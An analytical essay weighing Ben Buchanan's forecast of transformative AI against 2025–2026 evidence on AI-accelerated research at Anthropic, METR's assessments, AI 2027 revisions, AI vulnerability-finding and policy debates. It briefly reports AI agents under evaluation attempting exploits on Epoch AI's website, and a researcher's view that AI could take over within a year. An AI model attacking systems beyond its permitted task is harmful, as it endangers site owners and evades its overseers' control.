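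By May 2026, AlphaEvolve's uses ranged from physics to electricity grids, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). But the best evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from Anthropic.

### AI-led research at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers such measurements as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI laboratories.

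A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude-based grader rated how much of it AI had done. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of it.

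Anthropic therefore used its own models to grade its models' contribution. Nearly two-thirds of the work was collaborative but not led by AI, so slightly lenient grading could have substantially inflated the 26 percent figure for AI-led work. Leniency alone would not explain the rise from under 1 percent in six months, provided Anthropic applied the same standard to both months.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). AI also helps with much of the rest, which would raise the figure, while waiting for experiments to finish would lower it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's argument that AI would need to boost productivity about ten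 times as much as it did to double overall progress. Its author takes that to mean making staff work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough.

METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that the models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help. If that share applies to the added speed, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times their old pace without AI's help.

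METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4 if the data include other laboratories' models. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

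Others read the evidence similarly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were past Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

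Buchanan's claim about recursive self-improvement therefore has much better support in late 2026 than when he relied on AlphaEvolve. METR's finding fits less well with his emphasis on compute. More compute may still explain much of the progress at Anthropic, but if METR is right, it does not explain why the pace recently doubled.

### Finding flaws in software

Buchanan is more cautious about hacking, the field he knows best. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge to see whether machines could play capture the flag, a hacking contest. His answer in the ChinaTalk interview was "Eh, kind of." The machines could play against one another but were nowhere near as good as the best people, and they did not use machine learning.

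In 2020 he and several CSET colleagues published *Automating Cyber Attacks: Hype and Reality*. They thought machine learning was overrated as a tool for hackers but too important to ignore. As an official in 2023, he pushed for a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to find out what machine learning had changed. DARPA ran it in 2024 and 2025. Buchanan said afterwards that it "told us a lot", but he concluded only that there was probably something to the idea of machines finding flaws and then patching or exploiting them.

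By late 2025 he had an example from outside a contest. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for security flaws, had found significant zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws a program's makers don't yet know about. Google was also using AI to patch them. Buchanan said this kind of success wasn't possible a few years earlier, but he twice said he didn't want to overhype it. He said "we have a long way to go" and expected that highly skilled people would still have to manage the automation. He was cautiously optimistic that defenders would benefit most in the end, because developers could check their code before releasing it, but he expected a difficult transition first.

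These judgements describe a big change over nine years. Machines lost badly to human experts at the start and found serious flaws in real software by the end. But the judgements can't show how fast the change came, because a contest among machines and a search through working software can't be measured on the same scale, and Buchanan gave no flaw counts or success rates.

His caution probably became outdated quickly. Finding a flaw is largely a matter of reading and testing code, and the length of software task that the best models could complete roughly tripled between late 2025 and April 2026, from about five hours to at least 16. In October 2026, while an outside company was evaluating AI agents, the agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website, according to an incident report that Epoch AI published the next month. A handful of attempted exploits can't establish how good AI has become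 at hacking, but people who test such agents already have to plan for them.

### What the evidence implies about dates

By March 2025 Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. Google DeepMind published the AlphaEvolve paper two months later, so it can't have been one of his original reasons. Scaling could have been, but the scaling law gives no dates without forecasts of compute and ability, and he didn't offer those in the interview.

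METR's task lengths come closer to giving a date. Suppose the best models could complete 12-hour tasks in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12. If the length doubles every four months, models will reach a month in about May 2027, and if it doubles every seven, in spring 2028. Starting from the bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, adds five to eight months. All of these dates are before 2030, which lends some support to Buchanan's forecast, but they are for software tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's office trial showed that a model can do very well on tests and still fall short as an employee.

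Evidence that AI speeds up research can shorten an existing estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, but it can't produce one. If transformative AI is four years away at the old pace, doubling the pace makes it two. METR's full range would put it about 1.4 to 3.6 years away. AlphaEvolve and the hacking results support a claim about the direction of change but not its size, and Buchanan claimed no more than that about hacking.

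## How his view compares with forecasters, laboratory leaders and sceptics

In March 2025, Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Many other people were making similar predictions at the time, but about different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes about "powerful AI", which he pictures as a data centre full of geniuses. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute. Other forecasters predict when AI will automate AI research, because they expect everything else to follow quickly. A forecaster could be right about one of these milestones and ten years off on another.

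### What the laboratory leaders predicted

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI, and he told Bloomberg that it would probably arrive during Trump's term. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it to take longer. CNBC reported on 17 March, 13 days after the Klein interview, that he thought AI able to match people at any task was five to ten years away.

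Buchanan's date falls between Altman's and Hassabis's, but his target is easier to reach than theirs. Someone who agreed with Hassabis about AGI could therefore accept Buchanan's forecast too. Altman expected a harder target to be reached by an earlier date.

Of these dates, only Amodei's has arrived. He gave 2026 as the earliest possibility, so a later arrival wouldn't prove him wrong. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 but did none of it fully autonomously, and a data centre full of geniuses would presumably need less supervision. Altman's forecast runs until January 2029, and Hassabis's range doesn't begin until 2030. Elon Musk's forecast has already failed. He predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025.

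AI researchers as a group expected a much longer wait. Katja Grace and colleagues, whose earlier survey Buchanan and Miller cited in 2017, asked 2,778 of them in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task without help. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. A year earlier, the estimate from the same question had been 2060, and a 13-year shift in one year is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

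### AI 2027 and its revisions

A month after Buchanan's interview, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which, during 2027, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for the first year were on schedule, but that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

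Counted from April 2025, the takeover of coding was due in 21 months, at the start of 2027, and superintelligence in 33, at the end of that year. At 65 percent of that pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, which moves the dates to late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same dates, though they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay things further, before any speedup from AI itself. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent, which by the same calculation gives the second half of 2027 and the end of 2028.

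Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

A larger change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. At that point, a company would choose automated researchers working without humans over the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. According to a Chinese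 news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Kokotajlo posted that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

| Forecaster | When | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Buchanan | March 2025 | Transformative AI | Likely before the end of the decade |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | AI that matches people at any task | 2030 to 2035 |
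| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence | During 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

METR's study of Anthropic did most to change their minds. From its estimate of a 1.9-fold pace and its guess that AI accounted for 80 percent of the added speed, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate:

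$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. They also ran their older model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. Half of these reached the milestone by February 2027, but that date moved later when the simulations also had to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026.

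The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's study of it, so one mistake could shift several of the dates at once. 凤凰网 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the faster pace. At the low end of that interval, if AI were responsible for half of the added speed, its contribution would be 1.25 instead of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warn of possible modelling errors and could not determine why their old model had failed.

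Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Buchanan gave about the same date in 2025 for a much lower level of capability, so his forecast, which once needed defending against charges of hype, now looks cautious beside these. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

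### Does more compute suffice?

In March 2026 Buchanan still put compute first, telling the Practical AI podcast that data matters too, but that "the limiting factor tends to be computing power". Many researchers doubt that more computing power will be enough. In a survey of nearly 500 of them by the Association for the Advancement of AI, published in March 2025 and cited by the AI Now Institute, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

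The survey is weaker evidence against Buchanan than it seems. The researchers answered a question about AGI, while he forecast transformative AI. Developers have also since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning and of models that reason at length, so "current approaches" now means something different. Researchers who answered "unlikely" may have meant only that the laboratories needed more ideas, and the laboratories have since found some. The survey does count against the simpler belief that more chips alone will lead to AGI.

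METR concluded that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent speedup, though the public version of its report omits the evidence for this, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

The AI Now Institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, and it failed even by its own standards. Like current AI development, it depended on scaling up computing power and data. The comparison fairly shows that governments can spend heavily on AI and get little, but the current approach has already produced years of measured gains.

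### How much will AI speed up AI research?

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AlphaEvolve suggested "continued progress in AI rather than any kind of meaningful plateau". Someone could accept that and still reject the intelligence explosion that Lifland and colleagues expect, in which automated researchers build better ones at increasing speed.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the November update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt that most tests measure it well. The tests mostly use tasks whose results a computer or a person can easily check, and AI has improved rapidly on such tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trials, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

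In AI research, a computer can time a faster piece of code, but nobody can score a choice of research direction until much later. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than five times as fast, however good AI became at the rest. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends heavily on its research taste. In the median simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the rejected papers.

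Neither side has settled this. The simulations' estimates of research taste are based on the speed of progress, not on direct tests. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials, which they published in July 2026, before the release of the best current models. Reviewers also reject many papers by median human researchers.

### Capability or diffusion

Buchanan divides the AI competition with China into three contests: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to use them in national security. He thinks America could win the first and still fall behind. In the ChinaTalk interview, he gives the example of the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War without really knowing what to do with it. The Germans had worked that out by the Second. He says he is "deathly afraid" of the same happening with AI.

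Buchanan wants to know how soon after a company releases a new model the military and intelligence agencies can use it, including on classified systems. He compares the work of adopting it to redesigning factories for engines and electricity. He accepts that these agencies should move somewhat more slowly than a start-up, because lives depend on what they do. In The SAIS Observer's *Side-Channel with Professor Ben Buchanan* in October 2025, he described the use of AI in cybersecurity as still in its "early days", even though huge portions of cyber defence already relied on some kind of automation.

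Kapoor and colleagues go further, arguing that although advanced AI is transformative, the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in capability will. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. In their view, many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing institutions take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

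Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. They think the sceptic is right about trials but should also ask whether drug testing can become faster and more efficient.

Buchanan worries about classified networks and procurement as well as chips, which puts him with sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in this comparison. He might not like their label for AI, though. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats AI as a "normal" technology rather than a separate and potentially superintelligent species. When the host of Practical AI asked Buchanan whether AI was just another normal technology, he called it extraordinary and perhaps one of the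 most significant ever. But Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the two sides differ less about the size of AI's effects than their words suggest.

They differ more over slow adoption. Buchanan sees it mainly as a danger, because a rival may adopt AI faster. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, but also value them as a source of stability while the technology changes. The author Sebastian Mallaby is closer to Buchanan here. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), he argues that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country adopts AI across its economy.

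This makes Buchanan's date harder to interpret. If "transformative AI" means a system able to transform the economy, it could arrive in 2029, long before most of the transformation. The tank was invented about two decades before it was used decisively. On that schedule, AI that arrived in 2029 would have its full military effect around 2050. Buchanan uses the tank's history as a warning and hopes governments will move faster this time, but the example supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that technologies spread slowly.

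### Arguing from trends

Buchanan reasons from a few trends: compute keeps growing, models keep improving and AI has begun to help build AI. He has not published a detailed forecasting model or probabilities for each possible arrival year.

The trend argument suits his audience because an official can understand it in a minute. Buchanan told Practical AI that policymakers usually don't want the theory and just want to know what is happening now, and that his White House job was to explain AI, not to know more about it than anyone else. The argument also depends on fewer assumptions than the AI Futures Project's model, so a mistake about research taste, for instance, would not affect it.

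Formal models have many weak points. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that their original method, which relied on METR's task lengths, had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task AI must handle to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite length would be enough. The three now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speedup and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI makes engineers three times as fast, the result is two, and one doubling makes them five times as fast. They still have to judge what speedup would count as full automation.

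But readers can see these weaknesses only because the group published its method. It also published its odds, so when they failed in November, everyone, including its own members, could see that something in the model was wrong. No event could show that Buchanan's forecast was wrong before 2030, and even then people might disagree about the result. Nobody can work out his Brier score, a common grade for forecasts, because his "likely" could mean 60 percent or 90. The score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If transformative AI fails to arrive, a 60 percent forecast scores 0.36 and a 90 percent forecast scores 0.81.

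Buchanan later told Practical AI that everything he had seen since writing *The New Fire* had confirmed the trajectory the book described. That claim is also hard to test, because he said the fire metaphor was meant to suggest a very broad range of outcomes, and almost anything that happened would fit that range.

### What governments should do about it

The AI Now Institute objects to the debate about AGI itself. It argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", used to justify investing in AI companies and excuse the harms they cause. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed data centres' effect on the climate by saying people weren't going to solve climate change anyway. It says governments also have "an excuse to sit on their hands" while AI already in use affects their citizens, and it blames this way of thinking for increasingly aggressive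 export controls.

Parts of this have aged badly. AI Now called the models of 2025 shallow, but the best models can now finish software tasks that take an expert at least 16 hours. The complaint about neglect doesn't depend on how capable the models are, because a government can ignore present harms whether AGI is near or far. Marcus thought Klein was far too certain, but completely agreed with him that AGI will matter a lot when it comes.

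Buchanan has a good answer on export controls, because he justified them by what China could already do with the chips. He also told ChinaTalk that the administration hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up agencies' ability to deal with AI. That rebuts the charge of idleness, but it doesn't show that the new staff worked on the harms AI Now cares about. AI Now also accuses the Biden and Trump administrations of acting as the industry's "chief enabler". *The AI Grand Bargain* gives that charge some support, since it seeks government help for AI companies.

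Lee raises a more practical difficulty. He writes that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but he asks what that means. An official who accepted Buchanan's forecast in March 2025 would still have had to decide what to do about it.

Buchanan responds by choosing measures that make sense on any timeline, such as chip controls and more electricity. He calls some of them "robustly good actions". With this approach, officials don't have to bet on a date, but it also supports some of Lee's point. If the right policy is the same whether transformative AI comes in 2029 or 2049, the forecast adds little beyond urgency. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, draw a distinctive policy from their forecast. Because they expect automated researchers in 2027 and don't think companies are on track to align them, they want the industry to pause or substantially slow down, and governments to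 follow with an international agreement.

Buchanan would probably not favour a pause by the United States alone, since he would never advise a country to give up preeminence in AI. He also wouldn't advise it to stake everything on superintelligence. When Schneider pointed out that a rival could cut the power to America's data centres or fly drones into them, Buchanan agreed that having more data centres and keeping chips from China was only "the beginning of the competition". His programme therefore allows for transformative AI arriving earlier or later than he forecasts, though not equally well. Better security would help even if automated researchers arrived in 2027, but a power plant that takes five years to approve and build would come too late. Lifland and colleagues also want better security, because they think China could probably steal the method for training automated researchers.
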